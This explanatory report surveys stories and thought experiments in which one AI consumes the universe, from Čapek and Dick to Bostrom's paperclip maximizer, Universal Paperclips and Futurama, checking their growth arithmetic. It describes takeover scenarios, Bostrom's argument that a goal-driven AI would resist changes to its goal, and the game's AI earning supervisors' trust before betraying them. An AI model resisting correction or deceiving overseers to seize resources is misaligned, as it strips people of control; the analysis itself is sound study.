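# Stories in which one AI consumes the universe, and what they assume about speed and scale

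## What happens in a story where one AI consumes the universe?

A small group of stories, novels and games follows a single artificial intelligence (AI) from one computer to the end of the universe. Somebody builds the AI for a limited purpose, but it becomes far more capable than its makers, spreads through the world's computers and takes control of the Earth. It then turns planets, stars and galaxies into more of itself or into some trivial product. Its expansion lasts trillions of years in a few of these works, while in others it takes over the Earth within a week. This report calls such a machine a runaway AI, meaning one whose growth in ability and resources nobody can stop.

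### The shared plot

The plot starts with one machine in a laboratory or a company. In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (1994), a chip manufacturer pays for the computer as a showpiece. In Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a researcher starts a training run before a night out. In many versions the AI then spreads beyond its original hardware. Because it is software, it can copy itself to any computer with enough storage, and once thousands of copies are running, no single switch can turn it off.

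The AI can't take over the Earth with computers alone. It tricks or pays people to act for it, seizes factories and robots, or designs microscopic machines that copy themselves. Most of the human characters die at this stage, or at least lose any say in what happens next.

Once nobody is left to narrate, writers tend to hurry. The machine takes planets apart for material. The Sun supplies nearly all the energy in the solar system, so the machine surrounds it with a cloud of collectors that captures most of its light (a Dyson swarm, after the physicist Freeman Dyson). In some works the dismantled planets become computronium, matter rearranged to compute as efficiently as possible. Probes then carry the same process to other stars, and later to other galaxies, until no unused matter remains. Some writers stop well short of that. In the backstory of the video game *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017),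 a swarm of war machines that feeds on living matter strips the Earth of life but spreads no further.

Readers who know AI mainly from films may expect a robot uprising instead. Slate's *Killer A.I. 101* (2016), a glossary for general readers, calls James Cameron's film *The Terminator* arguably the most canonical text about killer AI. Its villain is Skynet, a defence computer that judges humanity a threat to its existence, starts a nuclear war and then fights the survivors for decades with robot soldiers. Skynet has a motive that people recognise and an enemy that can defeat it.

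In these stories, the AI usually has nothing against people. It could use the atoms in their bodies, cities and farmland for something else, and people matter to it only so far as they help or get in the way. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compares this to people destroying ant colonies to build a suburb, without any hostility to ants. The comparison answers the objection that an AI must hate us before it can harm us. But it assumes that the AI already has as much power over people as people have over ants, and a writer still has to explain how it got that power.

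The AI in these works is often indifferent to people, but not always. Williams's computer takes over because its programming forbids it to let any human being come to harm.

### The paperclip maximizer

The best-known indifferent machine comes from a philosophy paper, Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. He then imagined one whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. Later writers named it the paperclip maximizer.

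Bostrom first used the paperclip example to argue that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence might have the goal of serving humanity or an arbitrary one such as making paperclips, and it could pursue either equally cleverly. He saw no reason to expect it to want freedom from its makers just because an intelligent person in its place would. Later in the paper, he used the example to show how an accident might happen. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine starts to transform "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities".

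Making paperclips is harmless in itself. The trouble comes from trying to make as many as possible. A factory with an order for a million paperclips can stop when it has filled the order, but a machine trying to make as many as possible can always use more metal, energy and factories, and anything people keep for their own purposes reduces the number it can make.

People also threaten the paperclip count more directly, because they may try to correct the mistake. Bostrom argued that an agent considering a change to its top goal will judge the change by the goal it has now. If it wants X, and expects that wanting Y instead would lead to less X, it has a reason to refuse. Bostrom introduced this argument to reassure readers that a machine that starts out friendly will not deliberately rid itself of its friendliness. The argument applies equally to a machine whose goal is making paperclips,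 and he wrote that such a machine would resist any attempt to change that goal. He limited the argument to machines with a definite and clearly identified top goal, and he doubted that human beings have one.

The thought experiment was therefore a warning about the choice of a first goal. Bostrom still thought people would lower the overall risk by building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care and philanthropic values. One reason was that it could then protect them against other dangers, such as weapons based on advanced nanotechnology.

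Bostrom also set no timetable for the conversion of the Earth or of space into paperclip production, only an order of events. The paper's phrase "a matter of days rather than years" refers to the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and he hedged it with "may" and "perhaps". His point about goals would hold even if the machine needed ten million years to finish. Fiction writers often combine the two processes for the sake of the plot, so that a mind that grows within days also consumes its surroundings within days, but Bostrom's argument doesn't support that second step.

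### Growth in ability and growth in material

An AI grows in ability through a self-improvement loop, in which it improves its own design and the better version makes the next improvement sooner. Bostrom mentioned two ways a superintelligence could do this, by creating better hardware and by changing its own source code. A takeoff is the rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and a "hard" takeoff lasts minutes to days. The loop does not have to produce a hard takeoff. If each improvement is much more difficult to find than the last, progress may slow even though the AI keeps getting better.

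Growth in material depends on a different device, the self-replicating machine, which builds working copies of itself from materials it finds. Bostrom listed self-reproducing interstellar probes among the technologies a superintelligence would likely develop. One machine makes a second, the two make four, and the four make eight. The time a quantity takes to double is called its doubling time. Ten doublings multiply the starting quantity by about a thousand, and thirty by about a billion.

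This lets us calculate how long a conversion would take if nothing hindered it. Growing from a starting mass m to a target mass M takes log₂(M/m) doublings, and the total time is that number multiplied by the doubling time. The table applies the formula to a one-tonne self-replicating machine and lists the distance that the machine or its descendants would have to cover for each mass.

| Stage | Mass | Doublings from one tonne | Distance | Time light needs |
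|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 1,000 kg | 0 | A few metres | About 10 billionths of a second |
| The Earth | 6 × 10²⁴ kg | 72 | 13,000 km across | 0.04 seconds |
| The Sun | 2 × 10³⁰ kg | 91 | 150 million km from the Earth | 8 minutes |
| The Milky Way (ordinary matter) | Roughly 10⁴¹ kg | 126 | About 100,000 light-years across | About 100,000 years |
| The observable universe (ordinary matter) | About 1.5 × 10⁵³ kg | 167 | About 46 billion light-years to the edge | Light leaving now never arrives, because space is expanding |

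The Sun holds more than 99 per cent of the solar system's mass, so it can stand for the whole system here. "Ordinary matter" means matter made of atoms and excludes dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity.

The column of doublings largely explains why these plots feel plausible to a reader. The Sun is more than 300,000 times as heavy as the Earth, but machines that had matched the Earth's mass would need only about 18 more doublings to match the Sun's. If the machines started at one tonne and doubled every day, they would match the mass of the Earth after about ten weeks and the ordinary matter of the observable universe in under six months. Exponential growth also looks small until very late. Ten doublings before the machines finish consuming the planet, they have used only about a thousandth of it, and one doubling before, half of it is still there.

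Doubling the number of probes does not shorten the trip between stars. A billion probes reach the nearest star no sooner than one probe of the same speed, and even light takes a little over four years to get there. The machine with the one-day doubling time would use up the solar system's material in about three months, then have to wait years for its fastest probes to reach any more.

### The works and their timetables

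Writers pace the stages very differently. Isaac Asimov's short story "The Last Question" (1956) moves through them slowly, following a line of ever more powerful computers that outlives the stars. Williams, Branwen and the designer Frank Lantz move through them quickly. Lantz's browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017) puts the player in the position of Bostrom's machine.

| Work | Date and medium | What the AI wants | How long the stages take |
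|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov, "The Last Question" | 1956, short story | To find out whether anything can reverse the running down of the universe | About ten trillion years from the first computer to the last |
| Williams, *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* | 1994 (online 2002), novel | To obey Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, above all the law against letting people come to harm | New physics in under a minute; hardware nearly ten times as powerful in about 20 minutes; power over the whole Earth the same day; later an abrupt rewriting of the universe |
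| Bostrom, the paperclip maximizer | 2003, thought experiment | As many paperclips as possible | The Earth, then growing portions of space; no times |
| Lantz, *Universal Paperclips* | 2017, browser game | As many paperclips as possible | Some hours of play from the first paperclip to the last matter in the universe |
| *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* | 2022, short story | The highest possible reward score | Escape within a day; about a billion devices and the collapse of the human world within a week; rockets for the stars within a month; blank headings for the year, the decade and the century |

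Some of these times are plainly a storyteller's choice. In Williams's 1982 outline, a couple of thousand years separated the invention of faster-than-light signalling from full control over the physical world. By 1994 he had, he said, "compressed things a bit", and the computer in the finished novel works out the decisive theory while its maker is on the telephone. Branwen instead tried to derive a hard takeoff from the kinds of neural network and the scaling effects that researchers already knew in 2022, so his dates for the first week are closer to a claim about real machines than anything in Williams. The headings he left blank contain no claim about what happens in space.

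Stories in which one AI spreads from a single computer to every galaxy depend on three assumptions, any of which could fail while the others hold. The first is that an AI can quickly improve itself from roughly human ability to superintelligence, before anybody understands what is happening. The second is that its use of resources has no limit. Its goal must call for everything, as the paperclip maximizer's does, and it must be able to gather, power and cool all of it. The third is that people do nothing or act too late to stop it.

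The assumptions matter at different stages of the AI's rise. A thirty-year takeoff would not save the galaxy if nobody used the time to respond. Even a superintelligence that emerged in one afternoon would still be on a planet with a fixed supply of energy, more than four light-years from the nearest star beyond the Sun. The human response matters most near the beginning. In Williams's novel, the computer's maker thinks he still has a good chance of stopping it by tripping the circuit breakers in the basement, but he cannot bring himself to do it.

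## How did fiction arrive at a machine that consumes everything?

Stories about a runaway AI grew out of an older motif, the magic servant that obeys an order and then won't stop. In Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, then finds he has forgotten the word that ends the spell. He splits the broom with an axe, but both halves get up and fetch water, and the house floods twice as fast until the master comes home and speaks the word. The Greek satirist Lucian had told much the same tale in the second century, with a pestle in place of the broom.

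The ballad already has an order that doesn't say how much water to fetch, so no amount is enough, and a person who acts too late and makes things worse. But the broom never gets cleverer, and it floods only one house. Later writers had to explain how the servant could reach the rest of the world and why no master comes home to stop it.

### Čapek's tack factory

Karel Čapek, the Czech writer whose play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", moved the problem into industry in his satirical novel *The Absolute at Large* (1922). It opens in 1943, during a coal shortage. An engineer named Marek has invented the Karburator, a furnace that turns matter entirely into energy. Half a kilogram of coal has kept his test machine running for six weeks.

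The furnace in Čapek's *The Absolute at Large* has one defect, which is that burning matter away frees the God, or Absolute, trapped inside it. Anyone who goes near the machine feels religious bliss, and Marek's porter has already been converted. Marek finds this terrifying but sells the invention anyway, telling the buyer, an industrialist named Bondy, that it will earn thousands of millions and weigh heavily on his conscience.

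Factory owners install the Karburator because it is the cheapest engine they can get, and the Absolute then takes over their machines. In the chapter *The Land of Plenty*, it takes a day to learn how to make tacks, then makes them day and night. When the iron runs out, more rises from the ground around the building and pushes into the machinery. Tacks fill the yard, break down the fences and block the street. The narrator explains that the Absolute has no sense of measure, "even in the matter of tacks", because it is infinite.

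Bostrom's paperclip factory came 81 years later. Like Čapek's, it has a trivial product and a tireless producer that doesn't recognize when it has made enough. But the Absolute isn't a maximizer. It has no preference for tacks, and in other factories it makes thread, sugar, paper and banknotes just as freely. It also doesn't need people's belongings as raw material.

It harms them through the economy instead. Once tacks are free, nobody earns anything by transporting them, so a huge pile lies in one place while a town a few kilometres away has none. Shopkeepers, overcome by love of their neighbours, give away their stock and can't replace it. In the next chapter, *Disaster*, people in the cities begin to go hungry.

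Čapek explains why nobody stops this. The workers would have wrecked the factories and hanged the owners, but the Absolute converts them first. Civil servants spend a fortnight in prayer, then work so feverishly that each department produces at least 15,000 bills and decrees a day, which lorries carry off to the river. Only the farmers hold out, perhaps because small farms have few Karburators. They still charge for food (a gold watch for a kilogram of potatoes), and the narrator credits their greed with saving the world from starvation.

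The spread takes months and depends on people buying more furnaces. Čapek's narrator remarks that the Absolute might begin creation again if the whole cosmos burned at once, but the Karburators burn only a few kilograms at a time.

### Machines that make machines

The idea of a machine that builds its own copies, and so doesn't need customers, is older than Čapek's novel. According to a story in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, Descartes told Queen Christina of Sweden that the human body was a machine, and she asked how machines could reproduce. Samuel Butler took up the question in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which argues that a machine has a reproductive system if it can systematically make other machines.

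The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out by 1948 how a machine could, in principle, build a copy of itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin's history of the subject, describes the design. A building unit reads a tape of instructions and constructs whatever the tape describes, a copying unit duplicates the tape, and a control unit coordinates them. If the tape describes the machine itself, the machine builds a second machine and gives it a copy of the tape.

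A machine containing a complete plan of itself seems to need a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this by using the same tape in two ways, as instructions to follow and as a pattern to copy without interpreting it. Copying errors could pass from one generation to the next, so a machine's descendants might do more complex things than it could. The design left out fuel, energy and repair.

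Philip K. Dick's short story "Autofac", published in *Galaxy* in November 1955, deals with raw materials and repair. During a nuclear war, an Institute of Applied Cybernetics set up a worldwide network of automatic factories to supply the survivors. The war is now over, but the factories are still mining, manufacturing and delivering goods five years after they began, and they have used up half a dozen basic minerals. Each factory keeps to its own territory, but nothing limits the growth of the whole network, which has priority over people for materials.

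The network will shut down once its output merely duplicates what people produce for themselves. But it controls the equipment, so people produce nothing and it keeps running. Nobody can give it new instructions, because the war destroyed the knowledge of how to do it.

The settlers who depend on the factories try everything they can think of. They smash a delivery, and the truck unloads an identical one. They complain that the milk is "pizzled", a word invented to confuse the factory, and it sends a representative to ask for a definition. They beat the representative to pieces, but a repair team gathers the remains and an exact duplicate comes in.

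The settlers finally succeed by exploiting a shortage of tungsten at both the Detroit and Pittsburgh factories. They strip the metal from tools, switches and surgical instruments and leave a heap of it where the two factories' territories overlap. The factories' collecting machines fight over the heap, each side brings in allies, and deliveries to the settlements stop. Thirteen months later the network is in ruins, and the settlers rely on handmade tools and horse-drawn carts.

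O'Neill, who planned the bait, then cuts his way into the bottom of a wrecked factory and finds one level still working. It is firing metal containers into the sky. One has landed and split open, and machines smaller than ants are building a miniature copy of the factory there. O'Neill wonders whether some of the containers can reach escape velocity, which would spread the network throughout the universe.

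Dick's factories compete with one another, so they aren't a single AI. They also aren't very clever, and their representative announces at the start that it can't think conceptually. They grow because they have a fixed order to keep producing and machinery that searches for the remaining ore. In a 1976 note, Dick wrote that he had wondered whether fully automated factories might show the survival instinct of living things and perhaps arrive at similar solutions. Scattering seeds is one such solution, and the settlers' attack may well have triggered it.

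It isn't clear that Dick got any of this from von Neumann. *One of the First Fictional Depictions of Autonomous Machine Self-Replication*, an entry on the website History of Information, suggests he may have. He can't have relied on John Kemeny's popular 1955 article about von Neumann's machines, because Dick's agents had the manuscript in October 1954.

John Sladek turned the self-copying machine into farce in *The Reproductive System* (1968), whose title echoes Butler's phrase. The Wompler family of Millford, Utah, makes a walking doll that nobody wants and decides to live off government research money. Its Project 32 will study whether a self-reproducing machine is possible and whether the armed forces could use one. Orion Books (2011), one of the novel's publishers, describes the machines as made of identical cells that repair themselves, draw power from their surroundings and make new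 cells.

The result is a horde of grey metal boxes that eat any metal they find and build new variations of themselves. A young graduate seems to stop the first outbreak, but the boxes start up again, consume a small town and conquer Las Vegas. Andy Johnson recounts the story in *Silicon and steel* and sees the boxes as a forerunner of grey goo, the mass of microscopic self-copying machines that the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined in the 1980s.

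Sladek's boxes are closer to a single AI than Dick's factories are. The book blog Antick Musings (2024) describes the boxes as a mostly distributed system under a central intelligence. Toto Smilax, the scientist in charge, has programmed them to put his orders above any other information. He wants to cause as much pain as possible to as many beings as possible, and he looks forward to a world in which nothing but the System exists. Smilax can therefore control the boxes for much of the plot, but he is very unlikely to stop them.

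Smilax's scheme backfires on him, and the System ends up solving nearly all of humanity's problems. M. A. Orthofer, reviewing the novel for the Complete Review (2019), calls this a simple happy end to an otherwise much darker vision. The plot was already familiar in 1968. The same review quotes Edmund Crispin, who found the book funny when it came out but complained in the *Times Literary Supplement* of "the banality of the basic theme".

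### Lem's machine that does Nothing

Dick's seeds and Sladek's boxes have to travel, dig and build. The machine in Stanisław Lem's "How the World Was Saved" (1964) doesn't have to do any of this, and it gets much closer to destroying the universe.

In the English version by Michael Kandel, an inventor named Trurl builds a machine that can create anything starting with n. He tests it by having it make needles and negligees. When he asks for natrium, the Latin name for sodium, the machine refuses. It explains that sodium starts with s, and that a machine able to make everything starting with n in every language could make everything in the alphabet.

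Trurl then shows the machine off to his friend and rival Klapaucius, who asks for Nature. It fills the front yard with quarrelling naturalists. He asks for Negative, and it makes antimatter until a ghostly antiworld hangs above their heads. Klapaucius still won't admit that the machine is any good, so he orders it to do Nothing.

The machine sits still, and he declares that it has failed. He says he wanted Nothing with a capital letter, an active and complete Nonexistence, but the machine is merely doing nothing. While the two of them argue about the difference, the machine tells them to take a last look at their world. Things starting with n begin to vanish. Nonsense, naughtiness and nausea are among the first to go, so the world briefly seems to be getting better.

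Klapaucius assures Trurl that only things beginning with n are in danger. The machine replies that it started with n out of familiarity, but Nothingness also begins with n, so it can erase everything else too. With less than a minute left, it wants Klapaucius to say that it really is everything it was programmed to be.

Then things that begin with other letters start to disappear, including gruncheons, worches and pritons. Klapaucius screams that he takes it all back. The machine stops, but it has already erased the zits, leaving only a few isolated points of light in the sky. He begs for the zits to come back, but the machine can't restore them because it can make only things that begin with n. It offers to bring back nonsense, narrow-mindedness and nausea. All later attempts to build a machine for another letter fail, so the world remains full of holes, which in Lem's mock myth include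 the black emptiness between the stars.

Lem gave the machine unlimited power from the start, so it has no need to improve itself, copy itself or gather material. It starts because it takes a one-sentence order literally. Vanity slows it down, and that delay is the only reason Klapaucius has time to speak. The machine explains afterwards that if it had removed everything at once, it would have gone too, and nobody would have remained to confirm that it had carried out the order.

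Unlike the apprentice, he knows the word that stops the servant, and the servant obeys at once, but most of the stars are already gone. Many later stories depend on whether anybody can reach the off switch. In Lem's earlier story, the switch works but is used too late to undo anything.

### Where the self-improvement loop came in

The Karburator, the autofacs and Trurl's machine are dangerous without becoming any more intelligent. The self-improvement loop came into fiction separately. John W. Campbell, later a leading science fiction editor, published "The Last Evolution" in 1932. In that story, people have become idle after building machines that think for themselves. When aliens invade, the machines evolve in a single night until they can out-engineer the invaders, according to a summary in Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity* (2026).

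In Campbell's *The Last Evolution*, one character explains that a machine can change much faster than life. The story also mentions a machine that can copy itself, 23 years before Dick's seeds, and the last machine in the line is made of pure force. Campbell therefore had something very like a hard takeoff, but he used it for a story about succession, in which the machines outlive the human race and don't convert the planets into anything else.

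In Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), a story barely a page long, a machine gains its power just as quickly without any improvement in design. An engineer solders the last connection in a circuit that will join the computers of 96 billion inhabited planets. He throws the switch, and a colleague asks the new machine whether there is a God. It replies, "Yes, now there is a God." The engineer leaps for the switch, but lightning from a clear sky kills him and fuses the switch shut.

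In "Answer", the machine grows only because people connect computers together. The change is instant, and their only chance to reconsider comes before they know they have a reason to. Brown didn't explain why connecting many calculators should produce a god, or how computers in different galaxies could work as one when light takes millions of years to travel between them. A "sub-ether" carries television pictures across his universe, and presumably the calculations too.

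Two years later, Isaac Asimov described the loop itself in *The Last Question*, and made it extremely slow. The story follows a line of computers called ACs, for "automatic computer". By the time of the Universal AC, humans have no part in making them. Each one designs and builds a better successor, and needs a million years or more to collect the data for it. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form as an "intelligence explosion" nine years after Asimov's story. Asimov assumes that the machines have to learn about the universe before they can improve, so greater intelligence doesn't by itself make the next step quick.

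They don't consume the universe either. Their ancestor Multivac fills miles of underground chambers, and a later model covers a hundred square miles, but then the hardware shrinks. The Galactic AC is a thousand feet across. The Universal AC looks like a globe two feet wide, with most of its workings in hyperspace, and the later Cosmic AC takes up no ordinary space.

In Asimov's story, people fill the galaxies, not computers. The computers have made them immortal, and their population doubles every ten years. A character named MQ-17J calculates that they will fill a thousand galaxies in a century, a million in a thousand years and the whole known universe in ten thousand. The first figure is right, because ten doublings multiply one galaxy by about a thousand. But Asimov underestimated exponential growth in the other two. A million galaxies need only 20 doublings, or 200 years, and the hundred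 billion in his universe need 37, or about 370 years.

Energy runs short even sooner. Humanity uses two of the thousand units of energy that its home galaxy gives off each year, so its use would exceed the supply after nine more doublings. Distance would limit people far more than either, but Asimov removed that limit with instant travel through hyperspace. Nobody in the story tries to stop the computers or has a reason to. The last human minds merge with AC as the stars go out, and AC then works out how to reverse the decay of the universe and starts a new universe.

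The table sets these works against the three assumptions on which the modern version depends.

| Work | Does the machine rapidly improve itself? | Is its use of resources unlimited? | Do people fail to stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Čapek, 1922 | No, though it learns a trade in a day | Its output is, but only on Earth | Yes, apart from the farmers |
| Campbell, 1932 | Yes, overnight | No | People die out |
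| Brown, 1954 | No, people join existing machines | The story ends too soon to tell | Yes, within seconds |
| Dick, 1955 | No | Yes, and perhaps beyond the Earth | They destroy the factories but not the seeds |
| Asimov, 1956 | It improves, over a million years or more per step | No, people fill the galaxies | Nobody tries |
| Lem, 1964 | No | It erases things instead of using them | No, but the losses are permanent |
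| Sladek, 1968 | No, though its copies vary | It eats any metal | At first, but it turns out to be useful |

Stories of human failure and boundless appetite go back to the sorcerer's apprentice and his broom. Fiction had rapidly self-improving machines from 1932, but none of these writers made such a machine consume its surroundings too. Seven works are a small sample, and a forgotten magazine story may have combined the two ideas earlier. Still, it makes sense that writers kept them separate. A mindless consumer is frightening because nobody can reason with it, and greater intelligence would have spoiled Čapek's and Dick's satire of production that serves no one.

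In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a computer improves its own hardware and then rewrites the universe.

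## What do the comic versions mock?

Williams tells that story seriously. The game designer Frank Lantz told much the same story of a rise to power about a machine that makes office supplies, and the cartoon series *Futurama* told it about a lazy robot. Both mostly mock people who chase a rising number, and only occasionally the fear of AI.

Lantz released *Universal Paperclips* on 9 October 2017. It is what players call an incremental or clicker game. In *The Ontology of Incremental Games*, Schmalzer (2019) borrows the designer Alexander King's definition of the genre, in which a number goes up with little or no effort and the player can spend it to make it go up faster.

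The genre began partly as a joke. In *Cow Clicker* (2010), Ian Bogost's parody of Facebook games, the player gets a cow, clicks on it, and has to wait six hours before clicking again. Bogost wanted to show how manipulative such games were, but more than 50,000 people started playing within a few months, many of them without irony. Lantz thought he could make it more fun. Bogost told him he was missing the point, according to *2017*, an essay on Lantz's game in the series 50 Years of Text Games. Lantz's game also satirized compulsion, and many of its two million players couldn't stop playing it.

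### From the first clip to the last customer

The game opens with a count of zero and a button labelled "Make Paperclip". Each click turns an inch of wire into a clip, which goes on sale for 25 cents. The player adjusts the price, buys more wire and soon buys AutoClippers, which make clips automatically. Then production outpaces demand, so the player adds a new slogan, a catchy jingle and finally "Hypno Harmonics", which uses special frequencies to influence customers. Public demand can reach 30,000 per cent. A reviewer in Vice wondered what a world that needed so many paperclips would look like, and whether it would have paperclip houses and paperclip religions.

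After 2,000 clips, a message announces "Trust-Constrained Self-Modification", which means the AI can improve itself only as far as its human supervisors trust it. The supervisors, who never appear, grant it points of trust, and it can exchange each point for a processor or a unit of memory. Processors produce "operations", which the AI uses for research, and memory limits how many operations it can store.

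Making clips earns trust, but each new point takes about 60 per cent more clips than the last. The guide on Fandom gives the milestones as 2,000, 3,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 13,000 clips and so on, each the sum of the two before it. A player who relied on clips alone would need hundreds of sextillions of them (a sextillion is 10²¹) to reach the 100 points that the next phase requires.

Good deeds earn trust faster. In the game, a cure for cancer earns 10 points, world peace 12, an end to global warming 15 and a cure for male baldness 20. The supervisors also give trust in return for cash. "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" earns one point, the same as writing a limerick. It is named after a real proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who suggested that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

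With 100 points, the player can release the HypnoDrones. Their name flashes on the screen, and the player reads in the log that all of the Earth's resources are now available for making clips. Money, demand and trust no longer matter. Schmalzer points out that the player never learns exactly what has happened to people, because the display shows only what helps the machine make paperclips. Lantz planned this betrayal from the start. In PCGamesInsider.biz's *Going where no clicker game has gone before*, he explained that the AI would do amazing things to prove its loyalty, then throw it all "under the bus" as soon as it could.

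### Why growth stalls and starts again

The Earth now appears as 6 octillion grams of available matter (6 × 10²⁷), which is its real mass. Harvester drones collect the matter, wire drones turn it into wire, and factories make the clips. Solar farms supply the power.

Progress is slow at first. One screen in *2017* shows 2,296 harvester drones collecting 4.8 quadrillion grams a second, and at that rate the Earth would last about 39,000 years. Buying more machines brings diminishing returns because each costs more than the one before. The first factory costs 100 million clips, and the seventh, which does the same work, costs about 15 trillion.

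The prices that Fandom lists for harvester drones fit a formula in which the *n*th drone costs about *n*^2.25 million clips. If clip production depended only on the number of drones, and the player spent every clip on more of them, the total number of clips made would keep rising, but each doubling would take about 1.6 times as long as the last. That growth is slower than exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time.

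With 5,000 drones, the player can end the slowdown with an upgrade that makes every drone a thousand times as productive. That alone would cut the 39,000 years to 39. With 50,000, another upgrade lets each extra drone raise the output of all the others, and the drones soon use up the planet. Throughout the game, progress slows until an upgrade speeds it up again.

| Phase | What holds growth back | What gets it moving again |
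|---|---|---|
| Clips by hand | The speed of the player's finger | AutoClippers |
| Sales to the public | Demand, money and wire | Marketing and better ways of making wire |
| Self-improvement | Human trust | Cures, world peace, gifts of money |
| Converting the Earth | The output of drones and factories, and their power supply | Upgrades that multiply the output of every machine |
| Space | The number of probes, then the matter within their reach | Probes that copy themselves, then faster exploration |

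The Vice reviewer found that a player who picks the wrong upgrades may have to leave the game running for days, and remarked that this was hardly the runaway growth that believers in the singularity predict. But Lantz made sure that the player can always progress. A player who runs out of both wire and money can beg the supervisors for another spool by giving up one point of trust. A real machine has no designer to ensure that there is always another upgrade to find.

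### The counter that stays at zero

When the Earth is used up, the player starts launching self-copying probes. Each launch uses 100 quadrillion clips, however many probes already exist. If the copies outnumber the losses and the player leaves the settings alone, the fleet grows exponentially. In another screen from *2017*, the player has launched 2,385 probes, which have 77.6 octillion descendants.

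Even so, that player has explored less than 0.007 per cent of the universe. The Vice reviewer had a friend whose counter read 0.000000000000 per cent for a very long time. Then it began to rise, and over the next few hours it sped up, reaching 1 per cent and then 20.

The universe in Frank Lantz's game *Universal Paperclips* contains enough matter for 30 septendecillion paperclips, or 3 × 10⁵⁵. The game turns a gram of matter into an inch of wire and an inch of wire into one clip, and a real paperclip also weighs about a gram. The game's universe therefore has a mass of 3 × 10⁵² kilograms. The ordinary matter in the observable universe comes to about 1.5 × 10⁵³ kilograms, so Lantz's figure is too low by a factor of five, which is only a little more than two doublings.

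Growing from one clip to the mass of the Earth takes about 92 doublings, and reaching the end of the game takes another 92, so a player who has just consumed the whole planet has completed only half the doublings.

The counter shows twelve decimal places, so the smallest share it can display is one part in 10¹⁴, or about 150 million times the mass of the Sun in the game's universe. If the matter the probes had found doubled at a steady rate, starting from the Earth's mass, the counter would stay at zero for roughly the first 45 doublings. It would take another 40 to reach 1 per cent and fewer than seven more to reach 100 per cent. The real doubling time varies because players keep changing the probes' settings, but the counter still stays near zero for a long time and then rises suddenly.

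Lantz wanted players to feel this. In GamesBeat's *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips*, he said that the human brain isn't really designed to understand exponential growth intuitively, and that a good clicker game lets people hold such patterns in their hands. The counter does this well, since even a reader who has followed the arithmetic above can be surprised when the number finally moves.

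The game has no map, however. The rate at which probes find matter depends on how many there are and on their settings for speed and exploration, but the probes have no positions, so a new one never has to cross space that its neighbours have already emptied. Real probes spreading out from one planet at a constant speed would fill a sphere, and its volume would grow with the cube of the time. The counter would then reach 1 per cent about a fifth of the way through the expansion, with no rush at the end. Players often wait minutes or hours for research, but they never have to wait for a probe to arrive, which could take millions of years in reality.

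The game includes energy use, but the amounts are absurdly small. The machines on the earlier screen, with its 2,296 harvester drones, use about 7,000 megawatts in total, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors, to dig up 4.8 billion tonnes of the Earth every second. That is about 0.0015 joules per kilogram, enough to lift each kilogram a seventh of a millimetre.

### The Professor's equation

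In the *Futurama* episode "Benderama", first broadcast on 23 June 2011, a robot nearly ends the world by copying himself to avoid folding two sweaters. Professor Farnsworth has invented a machine that scans an object and makes two smaller copies of it from any other matter. The robot, Bender, puts the machine inside his chest and makes two little Benders to do the folding. Each of them contains a copy of the machine and is just as lazy as he is, so each makes two more. By the eleventh generation there are 2,046 copies, according to the episode's entry in The Infosphere, a fan encyclopedia.

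The Professor shows the crew an equation for the total mass of the Benders:

Σ (from n = 0 to ∞) of 2ⁿ × M₀ / (2ⁿ(n + 1))

Here M₀ is the mass of the original Bender and 2ⁿ is the number of Benders in generation *n*. The forum thread *Is the Futurama Infinite Series Calculation Correct?* and episode *149* (2011) of the Math Mutation podcast give the same terms. The Professor announces that the equation is divergent, meaning the sum has no upper limit, and everyone gasps.

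He is right that it diverges. The two 2ⁿs cancel, leaving M₀ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …), where the sum in brackets is the harmonic series. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms and the next eight, so the total eventually passes any number. But each extra half needs twice as many terms as the one before. If the Benders produced one generation a second, their total mass after a year would be about 18 Benders. The number of generations needed to match the mass of the Earth would have about ten billion trillion digits.

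The equation doesn't fit the story either. Bender calls his first copies 60 per cent scale replicas. If they are 60 per cent of his height, width and depth, each has 0.6³, or 21.6 per cent, of his mass, and the pair has 43.2 per cent. The total mass, in Benders, is then 1 + 0.432 + 0.432² + …, which equals 1/(1 − 0.432). *Math and Physics of Benderama* (2011) gives this as about 1.76 Benders, however long the copying goes on.

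The Earth is in more danger if each copy has 60 per cent of its parent's *mass*. Each generation then weighs 1.2 times as much as the last, so the total grows exponentially. But the copies keep shrinking. If the original Bender weighs 238 kilograms, the figure in the same post, they would be as light as a hydrogen atom after about 131 generations. All the Benders together would then weigh about 34 billion tonnes, less than a hundred-billionth of the Earth's mass.

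The writers may have left the 2ⁿs in just because they wanted something that looked difficult, as one person in the forum thread suspected. Still, the scene works as a parody of the doom argument. The Professor shows that the growth has no limit, and the crew conclude that the end is near, but a series without a limit can grow as slowly as you like.

The episode handles fuel better at first. The crew kill all the copies but one, whose microscopic descendants start to eat the furniture. Leela, the ship's captain, points out that Benders run on alcohol and will drink all the alcohol in the world long before they can eat the world itself. They do, and they begin to die. Then the smallest ones, now the size of atoms, learn to make alcohol out of water and carbon dioxide. Burning alcohol produces water and carbon dioxide, so turning them back into alcohol takes at least as much energy as the Benders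 can get from it. They would need another source of power, which the episode doesn't give them.

The copies leave the Earth after Bender asks them to help fight poverty and disease, because they don't want to do even a quintillionth of the work. Their laziness saves the planet, much as vanity slowed down Lem's machine.

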